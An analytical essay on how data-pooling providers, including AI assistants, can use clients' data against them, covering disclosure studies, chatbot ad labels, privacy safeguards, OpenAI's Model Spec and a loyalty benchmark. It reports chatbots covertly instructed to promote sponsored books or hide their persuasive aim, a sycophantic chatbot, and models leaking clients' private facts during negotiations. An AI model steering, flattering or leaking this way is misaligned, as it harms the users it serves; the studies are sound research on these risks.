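The advisers in all these experiments could not avoid their conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. Clients had to guess how many dots in a large grid were filled in. They saw only a small part of the grid, but their advisers knew the number. Advisers chose between being paid $5 if the client's guess was within ten dots of the correct number and being paid $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

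Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the deal that put them in conflict with the client, compared with 33% when they knew the client would hear about it. Their advice overstated the number of dots by an average of 62 without disclosure and 8 with it. The share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, letting them decide whether to disclose worked nearly as well as requiring it. The client learned if an adviser had declined to disclose, which made declining look suspicious.

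Advisers who turned down the conflict of interest earned less on average, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice. A provider that depends on its seed sales would have to give up much more than a chance at a few extra dollars. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) raise a broader doubt about experiments that favour disclosure, arguing that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor whose judgement is biased by a drug company usually believes what she tells her patients.

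Field studies in medicine also suggest that disclosure affects advisers more than the people they advise. In a 2019 experiment by Rose and colleagues, a hospital told patients about their doctors' payments from industry before a first appointment. The patients learned about the payments but trusted their doctors no less, and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda studied a 2009 Massachusetts law that made companies disclose such payments. Prescriptions in the three drug classes they examined fell relative to those of doctors just across the state border, without patients having to read the disclosures.

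Competition may matter more than either kind of disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make things worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Labels on AI advice

People often fail to notice advertising that looks like ordinary content. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised it. The same seems to be true of advertising in chatbots. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people and two older OpenAI models, about half of those shown a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it. Hardly anyone clicked on the icon for an explanation, and far more people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop.

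In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how a label affects people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep, and had secretly chosen a random fifth of the books to treat as sponsored. 22% of people chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search engine that listed those books first. 27% did when they used a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, which was not a significant increase. The share rose to 61% when the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books.

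Some readers were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. Of these readers, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly different from the 61% who did so without the warning and labels. Readers who saw the labels correctly identified more of the promoted books, but their average score was still only 35%, compared with 18% without labels. The labels did not show readers how the chatbot treated the other books, and it persuaded people largely by raising doubts about those books or describing them without enthusiasm.

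The chatbots used almost the same tactics with and without the labels, so, unlike the students, these AI advisers did not exaggerate more after a disclosure. But a company whose labelled products sold badly could instruct its chatbot to push harder. The readers also lost little because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest, whereas seed that pays the adviser a high commission may well be worse than other seed.

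These results suggest that keeping a sponsor out of the recommendation matters more than labelling the sponsor. OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT are separate from its answers and don't influence them (Euronews, *ChatGPT will now show you adverts*, 2026). If so, they resemble the search engine's sponsored listings more than the persuasive chatbot. In June 2026, OpenAI changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right of each ad (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label*, 2026).

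Users seem to want this separation. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgements of chatbot answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. Labelling the ad shifted people's preference toward placing it at the end. People also tended to dislike the positions where an ad was easiest to see, so a company that follows its users' tastes may end up with disclosures that few of them notice.

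A more specific disclosure can work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, modelled on a European rule that took effect in August 2026, made no real difference. Nearly all of them already knew it was an AI. But when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

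Warnings don't always work, even when they describe the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to apologise. This warning was general, whereas the British participants learned exactly what the chatbot would try to do. That may explain the difference, although people may also find flattery harder to resist than a political argument.

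Telling clients about a conflict also helps more if they can do something about it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table largely removed sponsored recommendations from the answers of twelve language models. Clients can make that request if they know that an assistant has sponsors, but if they only know to be careful, they have to guess how careful to be.

### When the harm comes later

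All these experiments concern steering, where the client can protect himself by trusting the advice less. The farmer whose adviser earns a commission can treat the promised eight bushels an acre as four. At $4 a bushel, he would then pay at most $16 an acre extra for the seed. His estimate of four may be wrong, but it still gives him some protection.

A provider that sets prices using what it learns from all its clients can still give each one completely honest advice. It might tell a farmer the best planting date, which is worth $15 an acre to him, and the following winter charge him $60 an acre for seed it would otherwise have sold him for $40. If disclosing the conflict makes him distrust the planting date, he loses some of the $15 and still gets the $60 quote. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) studies this kind of mistake, in which disclosure leads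 clients to undervalue good advice. A software firm is in a similar position if its AI provider gives it excellent answers for a year and then releases a rival product. Distrusting those answers would not have delayed the rival product.

A farmer who knows about personal pricing can still get a quote from another dealer, bargain, or ask for a contract that forbids the practice. To do this, he needs to know about it both before he uploads his records and when he gets the price. A paragraph in the terms he accepted two years earlier will be of little use at either point.

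Even a farmer who understands the disclosure fully may reasonably keep sharing his records, since refusing gains him little while similar farms share theirs. Disclosure helps each client make his own decision, but this harm comes largely from other people's decisions.

Disclosure could still help by changing what the provider does. FieldView's promise not to use farmers' data for pricing gave it something reassuring to tell customers, much like the advisers who turned down a conflict so that they would have nothing to declare. Disclosure works best when it is plain enough for rivals, journalists and farm groups to use against the company. Vague terms may make the provider behave worse, since staff who believe customers have agreed to everything may feel free to charge them more.

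### Two disclosures for a farm adviser

A poor disclosure might read:

> We and our affiliates may use information you provide for our business purposes, including to improve, personalise and market our products and services. We may have a commercial interest in products discussed on this platform.

This wording covers personal pricing without mentioning prices. The farmer can't tell which products the provider earns money from, so he doesn't know which recommendations to discount. The wording gives him no reason to look for another quote, and his only choices are to accept the terms or leave. It is about as vague as the warning that didn't help the students guessing the population.

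A better one would come in two parts. The farmer would see the first before uploading anything:

> We sell seed. We earn about $8 on each bag of our own brand and $3 on each bag of any other brand. We use members' records, including yours, to estimate what each farm will pay. This can raise your price. If you delete your records, we can still make a rougher estimate from farms like yours.

The second would appear with every quote:

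> Your personal price for this seed is $60 an acre. Our standard price is $50. Half the members who bought it last season paid $40 or less. You can choose the standard price and keep all our advice. You have 14 days to decide.

Because the farmer knows about the commissions, he can tell which recommendations to doubt. He also knows from the sentence about deletion not to rely on a step that would hardly protect him. At the standard price he can save $10,000 on 1,000 acres without changing supplier, and knowing what other members paid gives him a reason to ask for a bigger discount. He has two weeks to get other quotes, with no salesman waiting for an answer.

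If farmers can always choose the standard price, personal prices can only be discounts from it. Poorer farms could still get seed they couldn't otherwise afford, which is the main benefit of personal pricing. But the provider could get around the rule by raising the standard price to $60 and giving discounts to everyone who wouldn't pay that much. Farmers would then pay exactly what they paid under personal pricing. They could at least see this from the figure for what other members paid.

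Nobody has tested this disclosure, and many farmers might click past it. Its greatest effect would probably be on the provider, which might drop personal prices rather than print the second part above every quote. The provider could also print a false figure, because a farmer cannot check what other members paid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the same weakness in their own remedy, since a company can misreport its instructions to its chatbot. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

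## Can data be pooled without giving the provider an advantage over its clients?

A disclosure leaves the provider free to use its clients' records against them, so the clients have to protect themselves. Other safeguards are meant to prevent such use. A provider can remove names, add noise to its statistics, leave the records on its clients' computers, restrict which employees see what it has learned, or give the clients control of the pool. Engineers designed several of these methods to keep one person's details secret, but a provider may still be able to set prices using what it learned from everyone.

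### Removing names

When Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026, sold its business data in bankruptcy, it agreed to de-identify the data by removing details that show who the data is about. Google won the auction at $10 million, ahead of a $7.5 million bid from the AI hiring company Mercor (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Google is buying about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, at less than two cents each, to improve its products and AI models.

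The flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. Google then agreed to leave out employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. A judge approved the sale on 17 November.

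These terms protect Spirit's staff and passengers, but they don't hide how Spirit ran an airline. The package for sale included fares, maintenance records and Spirit's own software, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The terms also call for a process that keeps the links among the remaining records. Suppose a mechanic reports a worn brake, a planner swaps the aircraft, and 40 passengers get refunds. Even with the names removed, the linked records would show how Spirit chose between a swap and a cancellation, and what the choice cost. In Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*, experts said the data might lose much of its usefulness if too much personal information were removed, so a buyer has a reason to remove only what it must.

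Unlike Spirit, a client that is still trading has a business to protect. Brown, who discussed the deal while it was still a proposal, points out that even the categories a company uses can reveal how it thinks. If a manufacturer sorts bearing failures into nine kinds and its rivals use three, an AI vendor can learn the better system from anonymous records.

### Differential privacy

Averages can also reveal a client's secrets. If ten farms paid an average of $250 a bag for seed, and nine of them paid an average of $245, the tenth paid $295. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) calls this a differencing attack. Differential privacy guards against it by adding random noise, which makes it hard to tell from the results whether any one client's record was in the data.

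Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the formal definition. Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ only in one client's record. *M* is the procedure that turns data into a published result, and *S* is any set of possible results. For every such pair and every *S*, the procedure must satisfy

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

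The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the result. Many systems use a looser version, which adds a very small number to the right-hand side.

Suppose a provider counts how many of 500 farms on good soil would pay $60 an acre for seed. The answer is 450 with a certain farmer's record and 449 without it. The provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of two farms, which makes ε equal to 0.5. The published count then has an 18.4% chance of being 452 or more if his record is included and an 11.2% chance if it isn't. The first probability is 1.65 times the second, the largest ratio this ε allows, since e<sup>0.5</sup> is 1.65.

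Kifer and colleagues explain how this limits someone trying to detect whether the farmer's record is in the data. If that person accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, they will detect the record, when it is there, at most about 8% of the time. The limit rises to 13% at an ε of 1, and at an ε of 3 the guarantee offers almost no protection.

The provider still learns that about 450 of the 500 farms would pay $60, because the noise shifts the count by more than ten farms less than 1% of the time. If a second count shows that only about 50 of 500 farms on poor soil would pay that much, the provider can class 90% of farms correctly by soil alone, which is above the 60% accuracy beyond which personal prices were profitable in the earlier seed example. Soil maps are public, so even a farmer who never shared a record can get the $60 quote.

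Differential privacy, by design, allows findings from pooled data to be used against the people who contributed it. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes a hypothetical smoker named Rick who joins a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. By the standard of differential privacy, nobody violated his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Kifer and colleagues add that a person in Rick's position might still strongly prefer that nobody had done the study.

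Differential privacy can even lower what a client gets for its data. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform pays each user only for the difference that user's data make. Differential privacy makes that difference very small, while the platform keeps most of what it learns from the pooled data.

A seller can also use differential privacy while setting personal prices. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning*, designed a pricing program that stops outsiders from working out a customer's details from the prices that later customers see. The seller still sees all the details. In a simple simulation with ε at 1 and a product costing up to $100, the seller's revenue fell short of what the best possible personal prices would have earned by an average of 42 cents a customer with 100,000 customers and 6 cents with a million.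 A large provider could therefore promise its clients differential privacy and give up very little of its profit from personal pricing.

Differential privacy protects knowledge that only one client has if the guarantee covers everything the client supplied. If it covers single invoices at an ε of 0.01, a farm with 300 invoices may have an ε of 3 overall, which is almost no protection. VaultGemma, a small language model that Google trained with differential privacy, has a guarantee that covers single passages of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who worked on it, explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact found in one passage but can generally learn one found in many. Brown's manufacturer, whose know-how is spread across twenty years of reports, would need a guarantee that covers the whole company.

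The noise also makes a model worse. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). It scored 11% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without the noise. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model on new Wikipedia articles. Its average accuracy score when writing about AI topics was 37.7% without differential privacy and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The private model left out facts it had failed to learn and also made up false ones. A fact had to recur several times before the model learned it, so an adviser built this way would probably serve a farmer with an unusual crop worst.

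### Training without collecting the records

In *federated learning*, clients train a shared model without handing over their records. The provider sends each client the current model. The client's computer trains it on local records and returns only the changes, and the provider combines everyone's changes into a new version. They repeat this until the model stops improving, as *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used the method to train the models that suggest words on its phone keyboard.

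Because the changes can reveal a client's data, some systems hide them from the provider as well. Suppose three farms' computers each work out how much less their farm would accept for its grain when a loan is due, and get 6%, 8% and 10%. The computers agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as +5, −2 and −3, add them to their figures, and send the provider 11, 6 and 7. The provider can't tell any one farm's figure, but the total is 24, so the average is 8%. It can now cut its offer to any farm with a loan due, even though it hasn't seen any farm's records.

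Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer Google system which guarantees that the company can obtain only anonymised, aggregated insights about a population. That protects people typing on a phone well, because Google doesn't bargain with them over what they type. But a grain buyer can use aggregated insights about its sellers to bargain better with them.

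Federated learning stops a provider from looking up one client's loan, and from building a store of records that a later owner could use for something else. The clients could also agree to own the model and pay the provider only to run the server. They would still have trouble checking the provider's work. According to *PoCoFL* (2026), institutions can't observe how the server combines their contributions, and the server can't check the quality of data it never receives.

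### Barriers inside the firm

With an information barrier, the team advising farmers may use the pooled records, but the teams that price seed, buy grain or choose new products may not.

Information barriers in finance have a mixed record. The economists Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found in 2008 that mutual funds tended to buy shares in a company after a bank in the same financial group had lent it money. Barriers should have kept the fund managers from learning what the bank knew about its borrower. The brokers that Di Maggio and colleagues studied apparently leaked hedge funds' orders but kept their own institution's orders secret. Firms seem able to keep a secret when leaking it would cost them money, so clients should worry most about barriers that the provider would profit from breaching.

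An information barrier needs to remove the incentive to leak data as well as the opportunity. Separate offices and computer systems help, but they do little if the person who runs a company's farm-advice business gets a bonus for selling its seed. KPMG's barrier failed partly because it was temporary and separated people within a single department. The judge in the UnitedHealth case accepted a barrier backed by customers' audit rights.

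Kifer and colleagues describe combining a barrier between teams with differential privacy, so that each team has its own limit on what it may learn. If the advice team and the sales team each have a limit of ε = 0.5 and share what they learn, their combined ε can reach 1, so the mathematical guarantee for each team depends on access controls and contracts that prevent such sharing.

A firm can restrict access to a whole trained model, but it can't easily restrict access to only the part that came from one client. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) notes that neither providers nor clients can readily verify that a client's influence has been removed from a model. Access logs are also less useful for a model than for files. They can show that a salesman opened a farm's file, but if he asks the model what farms on heavy clay usually pay, they won't show whose records shaped the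 answer. He might not even need special access, because he could sign up as a farmer and ask the assistant.

The provider has to decide before training what each model is for. To give advice, it could train one model on client records, and it could give its sales team a separate model that was not trained on those records. It would also have to stop the advice model from answering questions about what other clients would pay.

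### Purpose limits that an outsider can check

A *purpose limit* lets a provider use data for one purpose, such as planting advice, and no other. Google has built a technical version. Phones encrypt their data before uploading them, and Google's servers can decrypt them only for calculations approved in advance, according to InfoQ (2025). The calculation runs in a protected part of the processor, and a public log records the software. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* adds that outsiders could discover any breach, as long as the processors work as their makers promise. Google has since described such a system for studying how people use generative AI, in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025).

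This technology can enforce a list of permitted calculations, but somebody has to write the list. "Average yield by soil type" helps the provider give planting advice and also helps it set seed prices. Once the result leaves the protected processor, only a contract governs what the provider does with it. An auditor who wants to check that contract would need to see:

- who used the pooled data, and for which calculations
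- the pricing program, what went into it, and every quote with its date
- the provider's own trades and new products, with the documents behind each decision

With this material, the auditor could request two quotes for the same farm, changing only its yield history. If the price moves from $50 to $58, the program uses yields. The program might use the farm's postcode as a substitute for yields, so the auditor should also compare real quotes with predictions from the pooled data of what each farm would pay. If farms with high predictions pay $6 more for the same seed, after allowing for delivery costs and order size, the provider should explain the difference.

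A clean test result wouldn't prove that the provider had behaved. Kifer and colleagues likewise write that outside tests of differential privacy can expose a violation but can't establish compliance, and they recommend combining tests with code reviews and mathematical proofs. NIST, the American standards agency, has published guidelines for judging companies' claims about differential privacy, which would help with part of an audit. Clients should also have a say in who conducts the audit, as the flight attendants did with Spirit's data.

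### Older data and broader averages

Regulators imposed both a delay and broader geographic limits on RealPage's rent software. The two limits stop different kinds of misuse.

Delaying access to pooled data protects against misuse that depends on timing. Early harvest figures are valuable to a grain trader in October but worth little once the official figures are out. A grain buyer gains nothing from learning a month late that a farmer's loan was due on Friday. But soil quality changes little in a year, so a seed seller could tailor prices to each farmer almost as well with old data.

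If the provider can see only the average yield for each state, it can't use the data to set a special price for one county. But it can still trade on the size of the harvest, because traders want to know the state total.

Either limit has to apply to the provider itself, which normally receives the records immediately. An independent custodian could hold new records until the delay has passed and release only the averages. The delay would be acceptable for choosing next year's seed, but the data would arrive too late to warn farmers about a pest spreading this week.

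### Pools that belong to the clients

Clients can also run the pool themselves. In a *data cooperative*, members own the organisation and elect its board. In a *data trust*, an independent trustee manages the data for the people who supplied it. Either can hire a software company without giving it the right to use the data for its own business.

Dairy farmers have pooled data for more than a century. In 1905 farmers in Michigan set up the first American association for testing cows' milk, and similar associations, many of them cooperatives, spread across the country. Their records let breeders separate the effect of a bull's genes from that of a farmer's skill. A farmer whose cows give a lot of milk can't tell whether the bull or the feed is responsible, but if a bull's daughters outperform other cows in a hundred different herds, the bull's genes are probably the reason. The average American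 cow now gives more than four times as much milk as in 1950, because of better feed and care as well as better breeding.

The farmers don't control this system alone. The board of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, the non-profit that runs the national rankings, includes representatives of companies that sell bulls' semen as well as of milk-recording groups. A company can charge more for semen from a highly ranked bull, so farmers pay for part of what their records revealed. But the rankings are public and rate bulls rather than farmers, so they don't help a company work out which farmer would pay most.

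Declaring that farmers own their data achieves much less. *Towards Comprehensive European Agricultural Data Governance* (Atik, 2022) examines voluntary codes that do this, including a European one from 2018. A farmer may own ten years of records and still be unable to move them because another company's software can't read them or he couldn't negotiate the contract. Atik argues that ownership rights could even make these problems worse.

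A new cooperative also has to compete with companies that already hold a lot of data. Atik describes how Monsanto arranged to share data with several machinery makers, including Deere. In its decision on Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, the European Commission found that companies with more data attract more partners. Dairy farmers had the advantage of starting their pool before a large company had one.

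Members who jointly own the provider can still have conflicting interests. A large farm may learn a small neighbour's methods and then outbid him for land. Sellers in a cooperative could also share current prices and raise them together, as the government feared with Agri Stats.

### Keeping the records at home

A client can avoid the pool by running an open-weight model on his own computer. A farmer can also download a pool's published results and let his own software apply them to his farm. The pool's operator may then know that farmers with a loan due accept 8% less, but not that his loan is due on Friday. This protects him well when he sells grain but less when he buys seed, because the seller can look up his soil.

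On some questions, a farmer would learn much less without pooled data. Suppose he plants two kinds of seed on four fields each, and yields vary by about 20 bushels an acre from field to field for other reasons. His estimate of the difference between the seeds will typically be off by about 14 bushels an acre, too much to detect a true difference of eight. If 400 farms ran the same trial and pooled the results, the typical error would fall to about 0.7 bushels.

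The pool doesn't always have to be large. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Crop Yield Prediction in Smart Agricultural Production Systems* (2025), models for a single farm or a single crop predicted yields better than one model for all of them. Corn growers might therefore do well with a pool of their own, which would also be easier for them to govern.

The table shows which misuses each safeguard would stop if it worked as intended and the provider used no other.

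| Safeguard | Personal prices | Hard bargaining | Trading ahead | Copying a business | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | No | Hides who is under pressure, but not how such clients behave | No | No | No |
| Differential privacy for each client | No | Hides one client's limit, but not the usual one | No, because harvest totals survive | Yes, if only one client has the method | No |
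| Federated learning | No | Hides one client's limit, but not the usual one | No | Hides the documents, but the model may learn the method | No |
| Information barrier | Yes, if it holds | Yes, if it holds | Yes, if it holds | Yes, if it holds | No |
| Purpose limit with audit | Yes, if the auditor sees the quotes | Yes, if the auditor sees the offers | Yes, if the auditor sees the trades | Partly, because ideas are hard to trace | Only if it covers advice too |
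| Delay | Hardly | Mostly | Mostly | Gives the client a head start | No |
| Broad averages | Stops local prices | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
| Ownership by clients | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, though members may copy each other | Mostly |
| System the client runs | Only if similar clients also stay out of pools | Hides the client's own limit | Hides the client's own plans | Yes | Partly, because the model may already favour some products |

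## What should the assistant itself say and do?

Only the company, not its assistant, can keep sales staff out of clients' records, hire an auditor or rewrite the pricing program. But clients mostly deal with the assistant, and what it recommends, asks and admits can help or hurt them directly. A company can break all its promises about data while its assistant behaves perfectly, so good conduct by the assistant doesn't prove much about the company.

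Companies sometimes use this distinction to try to escape blame. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) warns that the more people treat software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Any rule about what an assistant should say is therefore a rule for the company that trains, instructs and tests it.

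### What the assistant can know

When a farmer asks whether his yields affect his seed price, the answer depends on a pricing program that the assistant may never have had access to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. Besides what it learned in training, it has the company's instructions, the conversation, and any files or tools the company has connected. It may have learned an old version of the privacy policy in training, but it can't find out what the pricing team did last week unless somebody gives it that information.

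The assistant can tell the farmer what the policy allows, admit that it doesn't know what the company does in practice, and say whom to ask. It can't honestly promise that his yields never affect his price, because that would be a guess, even if a correct one, and he would probably believe it.

The company can easily fix this by adding a few sentences to the assistant's instructions, such as "We use members' yields to set seed prices. We do not use them to trade grain." It then has to update them whenever the practice changes. A company with something to hide may prefer to keep the assistant uninformed, so that the assistant can honestly say it doesn't know. The company still misleads the farmer when the assistant gives that answer.

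### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has revised it since the October 2025 version cited here, and acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully. The document ranks instructions by authority. The most basic rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of the developer, which is a business that builds a product on the model, and then the user's. If a seed company runs its assistant on an OpenAI model, the seed company is the developer and the farmer is the user, so the seed company's instructions normally prevail when the two conflict.

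One of OpenAI's basic rules forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other makers of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan is thinking of upgrading but is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. It can recommend a paid plan if that clearly suits the user's needs.

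The rule doesn't cover a seed company's revenue. In another example, a shop called Acme has told its assistant not to bring up other shops and to steer questions about them back to Acme's products. OpenAI approves of an assistant that declines a customer's request to buy a competitor's product and offers to describe Acme's similar ones.

OpenAI also forbids an assistant from steering users toward "an agenda of its own", for instance by hiding relevant facts. This rule arguably doesn't cover an assistant that promotes a seed company's products on instruction, because the agenda is the company's. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override.

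OpenAI gives developers this much freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too heavily to lose customers. That may work for restrictions people notice, such as a refusal to discuss other shops, but a farmer is unlikely to leave over a bias he can't see.

OpenAI promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own instructions in ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue. Financial pressure could make that harder. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links the change to leaked documents that projected a $14 billion loss. Altman's change of mind is a reason to test ChatGPT's answers instead of relying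 on OpenAI's promise, even though ads beside an answer don't break a promise about the answer itself.

### Whose secrets does the assistant keep?

OpenAI tells its models to treat private material from developers and users as confidential when in doubt. In one example, a business asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside company's tool and publish a summary. The assistant should remove identifying details, check how the outside company handles data, and show the business a draft before publishing. Under the same rule, an assistant should not tell one farmer when another farmer's loan is due.

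OpenAI's confidentiality rule does less about knowledge drawn from many clients, and it may even help the company hide that knowledge. Suppose a seed company uses the records of 5,000 farms to estimate what each one would pay, and gives its assistant the resulting table. Under the rule, the table is the company's private material, so the assistant should keep it from the farmers whose records went into it. The rule applies regardless of where the company got the information or what it plans to do with it. Trade secret law might protect the company in the same way.

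An assistant normally shouldn't follow a developer's instruction in a way that misleads the user. If a developer allows only metric units and someone asks how many miles away the sun is, the assistant should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. But developers can mark an instruction as confidential, and then the assistant should neither confirm nor deny that the instruction exists. OpenAI would rather the assistant refuse to answer than lie, and permits a lie only as a last resort.

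A seed company could therefore tell its assistant to recommend the company's own brand first, and mark the instruction confidential. A farmer who asked whether the assistant favoured a brand would get a polite refusal and might guess the reason, but most farmers would never think to ask. However, OpenAI ranks obeying the law above developers' instructions.

Suppose the assistant sees evidence that the company is using farmers' records against them. OpenAI tells its models not to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative. This rule is sensible because an assistant that sees only part of what a company does could easily accuse it wrongly. But it means clients can't count on the assistant to expose misconduct.

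OpenAI also stresses that the *Model Spec* covers the model, not the whole product. Even if an assistant keeps a farmer's loan date confidential, the company that runs it may still copy the conversation into its pricing program that evening. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). If a company sells to its own clients, its assistant should make clear that it can't control what happens to a conversation afterwards.

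### Testing an assistant's loyalty

The e-book experiment showed that assistants can be very effective at promoting a sponsor's products when told to. It did not test whether a model favours its maker without being told to.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether an assistant protects its client against an outsider. They built 10,298 cases and kept 1,041 for the final test. In some, the assistant bargains, pursues a complaint or deals with an official for a client, and has to make progress without revealing private facts that the other side could exploit. In others, it has to choose the best investment or other option for the client, even though somebody has added misleading material such as fake endorsements.

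To measure leaks, the researchers showed the assistant's reply to a second model, which played the opponent and had no access to the client's private records. This model tried to work out the client's private facts. A third model then judged how much of each fact the opponent had recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call that score *s*, and let *w* be a weight from 1 to 3 for how sensitive the fact is. The leakage is

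*L* = Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose an assistant is selling a farmer's corn. It should hide that his loan is due on Friday (weight 3), that he would accept $4.00 a bushel (weight 3), and that his storage is nearly full (weight 2). But it tells the buyer that the farmer has to pay his bank on Friday and would like to move the corn soon. If the buyer learns all of the first fact, none of the second and a third of the last, the leakage is 3.66 divided by 8, or about 46%.

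The table shows the average results. The researchers gave the three small models extra training in loyalty and tested them again.

| Model | Private information leaked | Progress on the task | Correct choices despite misleading material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 6% | 63% | 71% |
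| Marin-8B | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Marin-8B after training | 13% | 62% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 19% | 60% | 66% |

Even the strong models made mistakes that could cost a client money. GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. The trained models' remaining leaks often came from backing up a reasonable request with a fact nobody had asked for.

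Asking a model to think about loyalty before it answered had mixed results. It cut Llama's leakage from 37% to 19%, made almost no difference to Marin's, and slightly raised Claude's. Training that rewarded a model for progress on the task, minus half its leakage, worked more reliably. The models don't seem to have learned to lie instead. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of the replies checked, about as often after training as before.

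The reward is open to question. A reply that completed the task but revealed every secret would earn 0.5, while one that did neither would earn zero. A farmer bargaining over his whole harvest might prefer the second. The cases are also artificial, and language models did most of the judging, although their scores agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 120. OpenAI has released newer models than the one tested.

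The opponent in these tests is always an outsider, so they leave out the conflict that matters most for a provider's clients. A seed seller's assistant could get a perfect score by completing each task and leaking nothing to outsiders, even if the seller read every word of the conversation.

The opponent in the test also knows less than a provider would, so the same leak would do more damage than the test suggests. If an assistant reveals that a farmer wants to settle by Friday, an ordinary buyer learns only that he is in a hurry. A buyer with pooled records may also know that farms with a loan due accept about 8% less, and can lower its offer to match.

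### Should an assistant be loyal to the user?

Companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that this isn't enough. They imagine someone who asks an assistant to buy a phonograph for under $450. Because its company has a deal with one shop, the assistant buys the phonograph there for $350, although another shop sells the same one for $300. The assistant has completed the task within budget and may have said nothing false, but the user is $50 worse off.

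An assistant's company might earn more from the expensive shop even without a special deal. Desai and Riedl mention a shopping service that takes a 20% commission. If both shops paid that rate, the service would earn $70 from the more expensive phonograph and $60 from the cheaper one.

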